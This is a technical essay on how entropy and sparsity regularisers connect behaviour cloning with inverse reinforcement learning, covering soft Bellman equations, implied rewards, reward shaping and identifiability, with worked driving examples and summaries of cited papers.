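# How regularisation connects imitation learning and reinforcement learning objectives

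## Cloning, value functions and regularisers

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a model that predicts which action the demonstrator took in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system instead learns to collect as much reward as possible over time, where the reward is a number that scores each step. The two methods use different losses, but under some conditions they produce the same policy. The question is what those conditions are, and what changes when the objective includes a regulariser, an extra term that favours some solutions over others.

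### States, actions and demonstrations

Both methods rest on the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. In driving, for example, the state s is everything relevant about the present moment, such as the car's speed, its lane position and the distance to the car in front. The action a is what the driver does next. Transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′, and they depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward r(s,a) scores each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ. At γ = 0.99 these weights sum to 100, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

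Some goals are hard to turn into a reward function. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of mimicking human driving, which the 1988 system ALVINN learned to do. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade off competing aims. Recording a good driver is much easier, and it produces demonstration data, a log of triples (s, a, s′) without rewards. Behaviour cloning uses only s and a from each triple.

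One more object describes a policy by where it leads. The occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, discounted over time:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the total equal 1. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omits it, which only rescales the measure. The paper relies on an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s gives π(a|s), so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy exactly also matches the policy. But policies that are nearly the same can have quite different occupancies. For example, two drivers can agree on 99% of their steering decisions and still spend their time in different places if the remaining 1% takes one of them off the road.

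### The cloning loss

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = Σ −log π_θ(a|s), summed over the demonstrated pairs (s,a)

Each term is the penalty for one recorded decision. If the driver braked, the penalty is about 0.11 when the model gave braking a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gave braking a probability of 0.01. This is the cross-entropy loss used in classification, with actions as the classes. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Up to constants, this is the log-loss for a Gaussian policy with fixed variance.

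To see what this loss does with plenty of data, one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence between p and q is zero only when they are the same, and the order of the arguments matters. Suppose the demonstrator brakes half the time in some state and the learner never does. The divergence from demonstrator to learner is infinite, because the learner gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes. The divergence from learner to demonstrator is log 2, about 0.69.

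*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the expected cloning loss into the KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the learner's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and the entropy of the demonstrator's policy. Entropy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how random the choice of action is. The learner's policy does not affect the entropy term. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cloning therefore recovers the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator visits, but the loss does not constrain the learner's policy in other states.

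A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a state that the demonstrations barely cover, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this compounding error.

### Soft values and the soft Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning usually works through a Q-function, where Q(s,a) is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. In the standard version, the best policy always takes the action with the highest Q. This is a poor model of a human driver, who does not do exactly the same thing every time. It also makes the cloning loss infinite if the data contain even one other action, because the policy gives that action zero probability.

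The usual repair adds an entropy bonus to the reward at each step, so that the agent gains something by keeping its choices random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the consequences. In a given state the agent picks a distribution q over actions to maximise

Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) + H(q)

Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, gives log q(a) = Q(s,a) plus a constant. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp Q(s,a). Putting this back into the expression gives the maximum itself, which is the soft value of the state:

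V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The policy is then

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

and the Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over next states s′, weighted by P(s′|s,a). An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average soft value of the next state. The soft value is a smoothed maximum that is never below the largest Q in the state and exceeds that Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. All these formulas give the entropy bonus a weight, or temperature, of 1. Because γ is below 1, applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single Q-function, so each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy.

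Suppose braking has a Q of 2 and carrying on has a Q of 0. The soft value is about 2.13, and the policy brakes with probability 0.88. If we add 5 to both Q-values, the soft value rises by 5 but the policy doesn't change. The cloning loss for one decision, which can be written as V(s) − Q(s,a), doesn't change either. Cloning therefore fixes the differences between actions within a state but leaves the level of each state free. The soft Bellman equation relates the levels of different states through the rewards and transitions, and most of what a regulariser can add to cloning concerns these levels.

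Economists derived the same equations from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, this agent has the same Q-function and policy as the entropy-seeking one, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them. Under either model, the exponential policy is a fairly specific assumption about the demonstrator, because it requires actions to become exponentially rarer as their Q-values fall.

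Maximising a reward plus entropy gives the cloned policy whenever the demonstrator's policy is soft-optimal for that reward. Such a reward is easy to find. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities works, with soft values of zero everywhere. The two approaches are therefore easy to reconcile in this ideal case, but they differ when data are limited or when the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never visited.

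To train a Q-function on recorded transitions, one penalises violations of the soft Bellman equation. The soft Bellman error is the difference between the two sides, Q(s,a) and r + γV(s′). Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, average its square over a dataset D:

δ²(D, r) = average over (s,a,s′) in D of [ Q(s,a) − (r + γ V(s′)) ]²

The equation contains an average over next states, but each record contains only one next state, which causes a problem when transitions are random. Kang shows that the expected value of the sampled square equals the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). This extra term is zero when transitions are deterministic. Suppose a driver approaches a traffic light that will be green or red with equal chance, and the soft values of the two outcomes are 2 and 0. The variance is 1, so even the correct Q-function receives a penalty of γ². More data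 of the same kind will not remove this penalty, and minimising the loss biases the learner towards Q-functions that give the possible next states similar values.

### Why inferring a reward needs a regulariser

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early treatment, identifies the main difficulty as degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. The worst of these is a constant reward, such as zero for every action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such a reward makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still finds constant rewards among the feasible solutions, and rules them out by adding constraints and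 choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy.

An entropy bonus deals with the problem of a constant reward more neatly. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that a strongly convex penalty on the policy makes the optimal policy unique. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy under a constant reward picks actions uniformly at random, so a constant reward can explain only a demonstrator who acts that way.

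Many rewards remain even so, and limited data make the choice among them matter. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write the general objective as

max over r, min over π: E_demo[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first two terms compare the expected discounted reward of the demonstrations with that of the learner's policy. The inner minimisation finds the policy that does best under the current reward plus entropy, and the outer maximisation looks for a reward under which the demonstrations do well relative to that policy. The last term, ψ(r), is a convex penalty on the reward. Ho and Ermon include it because an unrestricted reward overfits. Without the penalty, the learned policy must reproduce the recorded occupancy exactly. A finite log misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, so the policy would have to avoid all the unrecorded ones.

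### A regulariser as a prior

Many penalties can also be read as beliefs held before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the data by the prior probability of the unknown quantity. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the data loss and the penalty. Minimising that sum finds the most probable value, called the maximum a posteriori estimate. *Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems* (2026) lists the standard pairs: no penalty corresponds to a flat prior, a squared penalty to a Gaussian prior, and an absolute-value penalty to a Laplace prior, whose density has a sharp peak at zero.

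A penalty's shape near zero determines whether it sets small values to zero or only shrinks them. Suppose we estimate an unknown w from a noisy measurement y by minimising ½(y − w)² plus a penalty. With the penalty ½w², the solution is w = y/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 5 becomes 2.5. Every measurement is halved, and none becomes zero unless it was zero already. With the penalty |w|, the solution is y moved towards zero by 1, or zero if y is within 1 of it, so 0.8 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 4. The squared penalty is flat at zero, so it pushes only weakly on small values, whereas the absolute value has a kink there and pushes as hard on small values as on large ones. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017), a survey of such methods, describes the absolute-value penalty as performing selection and the squared penalty as performing shrinkage.

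Applied to rewards, a sparsity prior expresses the view that the demonstrator cares about a few things, such as arriving and avoiding collisions, and is indifferent to the rest. A Gaussian prior fits a demonstrator with many mild preferences. The term "sparsity prior" is a little loose, however. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, notes that under a Laplace prior only the maximum a posteriori estimate is sparse, not the full posterior. The exact zeros come from reporting the single best value. A belief that most rewards are exactly zero calls for a prior that puts positive probability on zero itself, such as the spike-and-slab.

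### Penalties on rewards and penalties on policies

A reward penalty is a regulariser on the size or shape of the reward, like ψ(r) above. The reward can be either a separate model or the implied reward, which makes a given Q-function satisfy the soft Bellman equation. A policy penalty is a regulariser on the policy, often on its difference from a reference policy π₀.

The commonest policy penalty is the KL divergence from the learned policy to the reference, charged at every step with a weight of 1/β. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) derives the policy that results:

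π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( β Q(s,a) ) / Σ π₀(a′|s) exp( β Q(s,a′) ), summing over all actions a′

The new policy starts from the reference policy's action probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher Q-values. In the earlier driver example, the Q-values are 2 for braking and 0 for carrying on, with β = 1. If the reference brakes 10% of the time in this state, the new policy brakes with probability 0.45, compared with 0.88 under the entropy bonus alone. The entropy bonus is also a policy penalty, because maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence to a uniform reference. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses a cloned policy as the reference instead of a uniform one.

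The two kinds of regulariser are easy to confuse because we can move the KL term inside the reward. The agent then receives r(s,a) minus (1/β) log( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ) at each step, so the penalty looks like part of the reward. Their effects differ at high strength. A very strong penalty on the size of the reward drives it to zero, and the soft-optimal policy for a zero reward acts at random. A very strong KL penalty towards a cloned policy returns the cloned policy, including whatever it does in states where it had no data.

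## The rewards and values implied by a cloned policy

A cloned policy that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for many rewards, of which log π is only one. We can find them all by converting the policy into a Q-function and then solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward.

### A free constant in every state

Taking logarithms of the formula π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) gives

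Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s)

where c(s) can be any number. Summing exp Q over the actions gives exp c(s), because the probabilities sum to 1, so the free constant is simply the soft value V(s). As in the earlier braking example, changing it leaves the cloning loss the same.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a Q-function has nk entries. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

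In a neural network classifier, Q is the vector of logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The demonstrator's choices don't determine the overall level of the logits in a state, which depends on things like the initial weights and the architecture. If the largest logit is 7 in one state and 3 in another, that is no evidence that the first state is better.

### From Q-values to rewards

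Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

Garg and colleagues call the map from Q to r the inverse soft Bellman operator, and its output is the implied reward. They prove that the map is a bijection. The formula gives each Q-function one implied reward, and each reward comes from only one Q-function because the soft Bellman equation has a single solution. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for single transitions, which equals the implied reward when averaged over next states.

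The bijection conflicts with a remark by Reddy and colleagues, who write that minimising the cloning loss does not in general yield a valid soft Q-function, meaning one that satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the true transitions and some reward. If any reward is allowed, every Q-function is valid. A cloned Q-function may still imply an absurd reward, but we can only reject the Q-function for this after deciding which rewards are acceptable.

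Substituting the cloned Q-function into the operator gives the whole family:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[ c(s′) ]

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for each choice of c this is the only reward with π as its soft-optimal policy and c as its soft value. To check that it works, guess that V = c. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s), which has soft value c(s), so the guess satisfies the soft Bellman equation. There is no second solution to worry about. (At a temperature other than 1, the temperature multiplies log π.)

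*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy with full support has an implied reward, so we can infer very little about the demonstrator from the existence of one. If the demonstrator did not choose actions in the way the model assumes, the implied reward may not be the one they were acting on.

### Shaping

For example, a driver at a junction might brake with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1. If c = 0 everywhere, the implied rewards are the log-probabilities, −0.105 for braking and −2.303 for carrying on. Both are negative, but the soft value is 0 because the average reward of −0.325 cancels the entropy bonus of 0.325.

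Adding 2 to both Q-values at the junction raises the soft value to 2 and leaves the policy unchanged. The implied reward of both actions also rises by 2, provided neither can lead straight back to the junction. Suppose that, one step earlier, the driver chooses with equal probability between a side road, which leads to the junction half the time, and the main road, which never does. The Q-values at that earlier choice have not changed, but the implied reward is the Q-value minus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, the implied reward for taking the side road therefore falls by 0.99 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.99.

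| | c = 0 at the junction | c = 2 at the junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q for braking | −0.105 | 1.895 |
| Q for carrying on | −2.303 | −0.303 |
| Soft value of the junction | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of braking | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Implied reward for braking | −0.105 | 1.895 |
| Implied reward for the side road, one step earlier | −0.693 | −1.683 |
| Implied reward for the main road, one step earlier | −0.693 | −0.693 |

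A driver who takes the side road loses 0.99 immediately and expects to gain it back at the junction, where one step later the driver receives a bonus of 2 half the time. Along any path, the terms c(s) − γc(s′) cancel from one step to the next until only the starting state's constant remains, so every policy that starts there gets the same bonus.

This is potential-based reward shaping, in which a designer picks a potential function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Here Φ = −c. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs in hand-made bonus rewards to bonuses that lack this form. Their main theorem is that this shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change risks a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment.

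That theorem concerns agents without an entropy bonus. With the bonus, scaling the rewards changes the optimal policy. In the last step of an episode, doubling the two junction rewards would leave a greedy driver braking as before, but it would raise the soft-optimal probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.988. The bonus also makes it possible to infer more about the reward from the policy. A greedy policy shows only which action is best, so in a given environment it fits many rewards that differ by more than shaping. A soft-optimal policy also shows by how much each action beats the others, which determines the reward up to shaping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any differentiable, strongly convex penalty on the policy. The recovered reward depends on the penalty, but the condition for identifying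 it does not. The extension excludes demonstrators who act greedily, with or without occasional random actions.

### When the constants matter

If the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, the constants don't affect comparisons between policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward in the family, so log π is a sufficient reward for comparing policies in the demonstrator's own environment.

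When the environment changes, however, different values of c can lead to different predictions. Suppose a new road layout means that the side road always leads to the junction. Under the reward with c = 0, both roads still have a Q-value of −0.693, so the model predicts that the driver takes the side road half the time. Under the reward with c = 2, the side road's Q-value becomes −1.683 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.297, and the model predicts that the driver takes it 73% of the time. We could not determine which prediction is right from any amount of data from the old layout. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. The rewards it recovers depend on the environment's transitions, so they can't simply be reused in a new environment.

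A second environment can help narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors. Comparing their policies gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknown soft values. If the two environments differ enough, either the reward is determined up to an added constant or no reward fits both agents. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

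With only one environment, the analyst must choose the constants by convention. Economists often set the reward of a default action, such as doing nothing, to zero. If carrying on is the default at the junction and c = 0 in the states that follow, then c must be 2.303 at the junction, and the reward for braking is 2.197, the logarithm of the 9 to 1 odds. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a least-squares criterion, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair. The paper states clearly that this selects one reward from the family and does not remove the ambiguity. Such a convention makes results comparable but adds no evidence about what the driver wants.

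### Maximum likelihood and min-max inverse reinforcement learning

The methods discussed so far clone a policy first and then obtain a reward from it. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods instead search over rewards directly, using a min-max objective like the one Garg and colleagues start from. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how that search relates to maximum likelihood.

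They study episodes of T steps without discounting, and the states and actions may be continuous. They give the entropy bonus a weight of β. (In the KL formula of the previous section, β multiplied Q, so the two are reciprocals.) For a reward r, let J\*(r) be the highest expected reward plus weighted entropy that any policy can achieve. The two losses for a recorded episode are:

- min-max loss: J\*(r) − Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ)
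- likelihood loss: −Σₜ log pₜ(aₜ|sₜ), where p is the soft-optimal policy for r

The min-max loss measures how far the recorded reward falls short of the best achievable objective. The likelihood loss is the cloning loss restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen class.

The proof rests on a decomposition of the return, which takes only a few lines. At temperature β, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

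β log pₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) ] − Vₜ(sₜ)

The recorded next state generally has a soft value different from the expected one. Call the difference the residual:

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

It measures the luck in a transition, and is positive if the agent landed somewhere better than average. Replacing the expected value by the recorded value minus δₜ, and changing signs, gives

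−β log pₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ

When we sum this over the episode, the soft values cancel in pairs and only V₁(s₁) survives. That equals J\*(r) plus a residual δ₀ for the luck of the starting state. Therefore

β × likelihood loss = min-max loss + Σₜ δₜ, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

This holds for every episode and every reward. Given the current state and action, the expected residual is zero, because it is a value minus its own mean. With unlimited demonstrations, the residuals average to zero and the two losses are equal up to the factor β, so the same rewards minimise both. The demonstrator need not be soft-optimal.

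By an identity in the same paper, the amount by which any demonstrator's reward plus weighted entropy under r falls short of the maximum equals β times the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes to that of the soft-optimal policy. Take a one-step episode at the junction with β = 1 and the rewards −0.105 and −2.303, and suppose a driver brakes half the time. The driver's average reward is −1.204 and the entropy is 0.693, for a total of −0.511, while the best possible total is 0. The KL divergence from this driver's policy to the soft-optimal one is also 0.511. Measuring how suboptimal the driver is under a reward is therefore equivalent to measuring how badly that reward's soft-optimal policy predicts the driver.

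### Random transitions and finite data

With a finite number of episodes, the average residual is generally not zero. But if the transitions and starting state are deterministic, every residual is zero and the two losses still agree exactly. If only the starting state is random, the agreement changes little, and the likelihood loss equals β⁻¹ times a min-max loss that uses the recorded starting states in place of their true distribution.

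Random transitions matter more. In the earlier example, the traffic light turns green or red with equal chance, and the soft values are 2 for green and 0 for red. With β = 1, the residual is +1 for green and −1 for red. If 7 of 10 recorded drives met a green light, the average residual is 0.4, so the likelihood loss exceeds the min-max loss by 0.4.

Next, add a bonus h to the reward of every action at the green light. The driver can't affect the light, so neither the soft-optimal policy nor the likelihood loss changes. The best achievable objective rises by 0.5h, but the recorded reward rises by 0.7h, so the min-max loss falls by 0.2h. Because this loss keeps falling as h grows, a learner that minimises it infers a strong liking for green lights from chance, unless the reward class or a penalty such as ψ(r) limits h. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that are linear in a set of features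 and bound the size of the weights. With more data, the recorded share of green lights approaches one half and the false signal disappears.

On this example the likelihood loss looks better, since it corrects for luck automatically, but the correction can make optimisation harder. J\*(r) is convex because it is a maximum over policies of expressions that are linear in r apart from a constant, and it stays convex when the recorded reward is subtracted. A convex loss has no local minima that are worse than the global one. The residual, however, is a convex function of the reward minus an average of convex functions, and such a difference may not be convex. With random transitions, adding the residual to the min-max loss can make the loss non-convex.

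Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a small example to prove that this can happen. An agent starts in state x and makes two decisions. In the first, action a always leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second decision is rewarded. Action a gives a reward of θx in state x or θy in state y, and action b gives zero. The data consist of one episode, in which the agent took b, landed in y and took a. The paper gives the likelihood losses for two rewards and their midpoint, and the other two columns come from the decomposition.

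| θx, θy | Min-max loss | Residual | Likelihood loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| −1, 3 (halfway) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |

A convex function's value at the midpoint between two points cannot exceed the average of its values at those points. The min-max loss meets this condition here, but the likelihood loss does not, since its midpoint value is higher than both end values. A high θy has two opposing effects on the likelihood. It makes the final action likely, but it also makes state y attractive, which makes the agent's gamble on b unlikely when a would have reached y for certain.

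The example shows that the likelihood problem can be non-convex, though one constructed episode cannot show how often this troubles real training, and the paper contains no experiments. Whether anyone can solve the likelihood version efficiently under random transitions remains open, whereas the min-max version has efficient algorithms, given suitable subroutines for online learning. (The paper's error rates are a separate matter and depend on the number of demonstrations.)

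### Plain cloning as a special case

The second half of the equivalence theorem starts from a class of policies instead of a class of rewards. Each policy p with bounded log-probabilities defines a reward rₜ(s,a) = β log pₜ(a|s). At the last step, the soft value is β times the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is β log 1 = 0. The step before it then has no future value to add, so its soft value is also 0, and the same holds for every earlier step. The residuals are differences between these values, so they are all 0 even when transitions are random. J\*(r) is also 0, so the min-max loss reduces to −β Σₜ log pₜ(aₜ|sₜ), which is β times the ordinary cloning loss.

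Behaviour cloning is exactly min-max inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of the form β log p, both on finite data and in the infinite-data limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards myopic because an agent can maximise them without foresight. Cao and colleagues find that many earlier maximum-entropy methods implicitly make the same assumption by taking the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

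This link between the two fields is weaker than it may seem, because the transition probabilities have dropped out. The reward was built to make every soft value zero, so planning ahead has no effect. With a more ordinary reward class, such as weighted sums of speed, lane position and distance to the car in front, the first half of the theorem applies. Its likelihood version differs from ordinary cloning because the learner must solve a planning problem to find each reward's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning has the advantage if a short list of reward features explains the demonstrator's behaviour but the resulting policy is complicated. Cloning does better if the policy is simple but no reward in the chosen class produces it.

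### What the equivalence leaves open

Several rewards can have the same loss, so the loss does not identify a unique reward. The formal theorem treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent because they have the same soft-optimal policy. The paper extends this result to continuous states and actions, where changing the reward on any set of state-action pairs with probability zero also leaves the distribution of episodes unchanged. On finite data with random transitions, the min-max loss can favour one reward over another with the same policy, as it did for the green light, but only by chance.

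The equivalence also does not improve behaviour in unseen states. Suppose the demonstrations contain no icy roads, and the cloned network happens to give accelerating on ice a probability of 0.99 and braking a probability of 0.01. The cloning loss does not penalise this. The reward log π is then about −0.01 for accelerating on ice and −4.6 for braking. An agent trained on that reward with reinforcement learning and an entropy weight of 1 would learn to accelerate on ice 99% of the time. To learn more sensible behaviour there, it would need a reward restricted in a way that connects icy roads to the states in the data.

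## Cloning with a sparsity penalty on implied rewards

Assuming that the reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state-action pair, is one restriction that connects icy roads to familiar ones. If driving on ice gives no reward in itself, an action on ice can only have value because of where it leads. Ng and Russell made this assumption in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and encouraged sparse rewards by penalising their absolute size, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Later work applied the same penalty to the reward implied by a classifier, so the learner never has to fit a reward model.

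### When learning a reward helps

In 2013, Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared cloning with inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning from Demonstrations* to find out when estimating a reward is worthwhile. Their error bounds favoured cloning because the inverse method they analysed had an extra source of error, but their experimental results were more mixed.

The test environments were Garnets, small, randomly generated Markov decision processes with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, 2 to 5 possible next states for each state-action pair, and γ = 0.99. For each of 100 Garnets, the experimenters computed an optimal policy and recorded it for 50 to 500 steps, with 100 recordings at each length. They scored each learner by the share of the demonstrator's value that its policy lost.

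One learner was a classifier. The other two, SCIRL and Relative Entropy (RE), infer a reward that is a weighted sum of features. SCIRL estimates the discounted feature totals that follow each action and feeds them to a classifier, whose weights serve as the reward weights. RE matches the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping the distribution of trajectories as close as possible to that of random behaviour. The experimenters turned the inferred rewards into policies by planning with the true transition probabilities.

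| True reward | How they drew it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | A separate normal draw for every state-action pair | The classifier wins as the data grow |
| Sparse | Non-zero for at most 1 pair in 50, with values between 0 and 1 | The classifier does slightly worse than before, SCIRL and RE do better |
| State-only | One normal draw per state, the same for all actions | SCIRL and RE beat the classifier |

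Piot and colleagues suggest that a normal reward is so informative that the demonstrator's choice depends little on later states. A mistake also loses little reward, because the next state offers similar rewards. When rewards are rare, missing one is a large loss.

The state-only result complicates this explanation, because that reward is non-zero in practically every state. But all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator's choice depends entirely on where the actions lead. This dependence on the future seems to matter more than sparsity, which is only one way of producing it. SCIRL and RE also had exact transition probabilities for planning, which the classifier did not use, so some of their advantage may come from that information rather than from the inferred reward.

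Another experiment changed the transition probabilities after the demonstrations but kept the same possible next states. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, replanning with the inferred reward did better than the demonstrator's old policy, which is the best pure imitation could have recovered.

### From a classifier to an implied reward

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, tried to give a classifier information about transitions without making it plan. Their algorithm, RCAL, starts from the large-margin loss, an alternative to the log-loss used so far:

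J(q) = average over demonstrated (s,a) of [ max over b of ( q(s,b) + l(b) ) − q(s,a) ]

Here q(s,a) is the classifier's score for an action, and l(b) is 0 for the demonstrated action and 1 for every other. The margin loss is zero once the demonstrated action's score is at least 1 higher than every other score. Suppose braking scores 2 and carrying on scores 0. The margin loss is 0 if the driver braked and 3 if the driver carried on, and the corresponding log-losses are 0.13 and 2.13. Adding a constant to all the scores in a state changes neither loss.

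The learned policy picks the action with the highest score. RCAL therefore treats the scores as the Q-function of an agent that always takes the best action, with no entropy bonus. The ordinary Bellman equation for such an agent has a maximum where the soft version has V, and rearranging it gives the implied reward:

R(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[ max over b of q(s′,b) ]

This is the hard-maximum counterpart of the inverse soft Bellman operator. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses it as a one-to-one map between the solutions of the two problems.

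RCAL then penalises the absolute value of the implied reward, estimated from single transitions:

W(q) = average over sampled (s,a,s′) of | q(s,a) − γ max over b of q(s′,b) |

The full objective is J(q) + λW(q). The sampled transitions include the demonstrations and can also include transitions from any other policy, even a random one. The penalty doesn't require rewards or the demonstrator's choice in those states.

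Suppose the data include two random transitions from the icy road. Braking led to a clear road whose best score is 3, and accelerating led to a ditch whose best score is 0. The penalty on these transitions is zero if braking on ice scores 2.97 and accelerating scores 0. The policy then brakes on ice, although the demonstrator never drove there and the margin loss alone would not have constrained the scores.

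### What the penalty assumes about the demonstrator

When an implied reward is zero, the score of an action equals the discounted value of the next state. The prior behind RCAL is therefore that a few state-action pairs have nonzero rewards, and the others get their value by leading to those pairs.

However, the absolute-value penalty adds up the sizes of the rewards rather than counting them. Suppose a driver passes ten junctions on the way home and drives straight on at each. The margin requires driving on to beat turning off by 1 at every junction. A reward for arriving home could explain this, as could a reward of −1 for turning off at each junction.

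If turning off leads to a dead end worth nothing, an arrival reward of 1.1 is enough, because it is still worth about 1 from the first junction. The ten local penalties have a total size of 10, so if all pairs count equally, the arrival reward has the lower sparsity penalty. But if turning off only wastes one step and returns the driver to the same junction, driving on is better by just 1% of its value. The arrival reward would then have to be about 110, much larger than the total size of the ten local penalties. So the sparsity penalty tends to favour explanations based on distant goals when mistakes are hard to undo, and on local preferences when they are easy to undo.

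The penalty also depends on which transitions are in the data. If the data contain only the demonstrations, turning off never appears, and the local explanation incurs no penalty. Driving on can score 0 and turning off −1 at every junction, which makes both the margin loss and the penalty zero. Such a solution exists whenever the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and the model can set each score separately. With demonstrations alone, the penalty can therefore affect behaviour in other states only through how the model generalises.

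Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some are sparser than others. For example, a driver who loses 1 per step until reaching home has a dense reward. Shaping with c = 100 in every state except home turns it into a reward of 0 for every step except the last, which earns 99, without changing the optimal policy. The penalty differs between such versions, so it helps to set the constants that cloning leaves undetermined.

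A sparse reward can lead to a policy that often departs from the demonstrated actions. If the driver moves house, a single reward changes, but the best action may change at every junction. A penalty on the number of departures would be small for one or two new turns and large for a whole new route, however simple the reason for it.

### Random transitions and local minima

When transitions are random, the sampled penalty differs from the penalty on the true implied reward. Suppose the best next scores at the traffic light are 2 for green and 0 for red, and the two colours are equally likely. A score of 0.99 before the light then has an implied reward of zero, but the two possible samples give −0.99 and 0.99, so the average absolute value is 0.99.

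By Jensen's inequality, an average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so with enough data the sampled penalty is an upper bound on the true one. Piot and colleagues find this reassuring, because a q with a small sampled penalty must also have small implied rewards. But a q with perfectly sparse implied rewards can still have a large sampled penalty.

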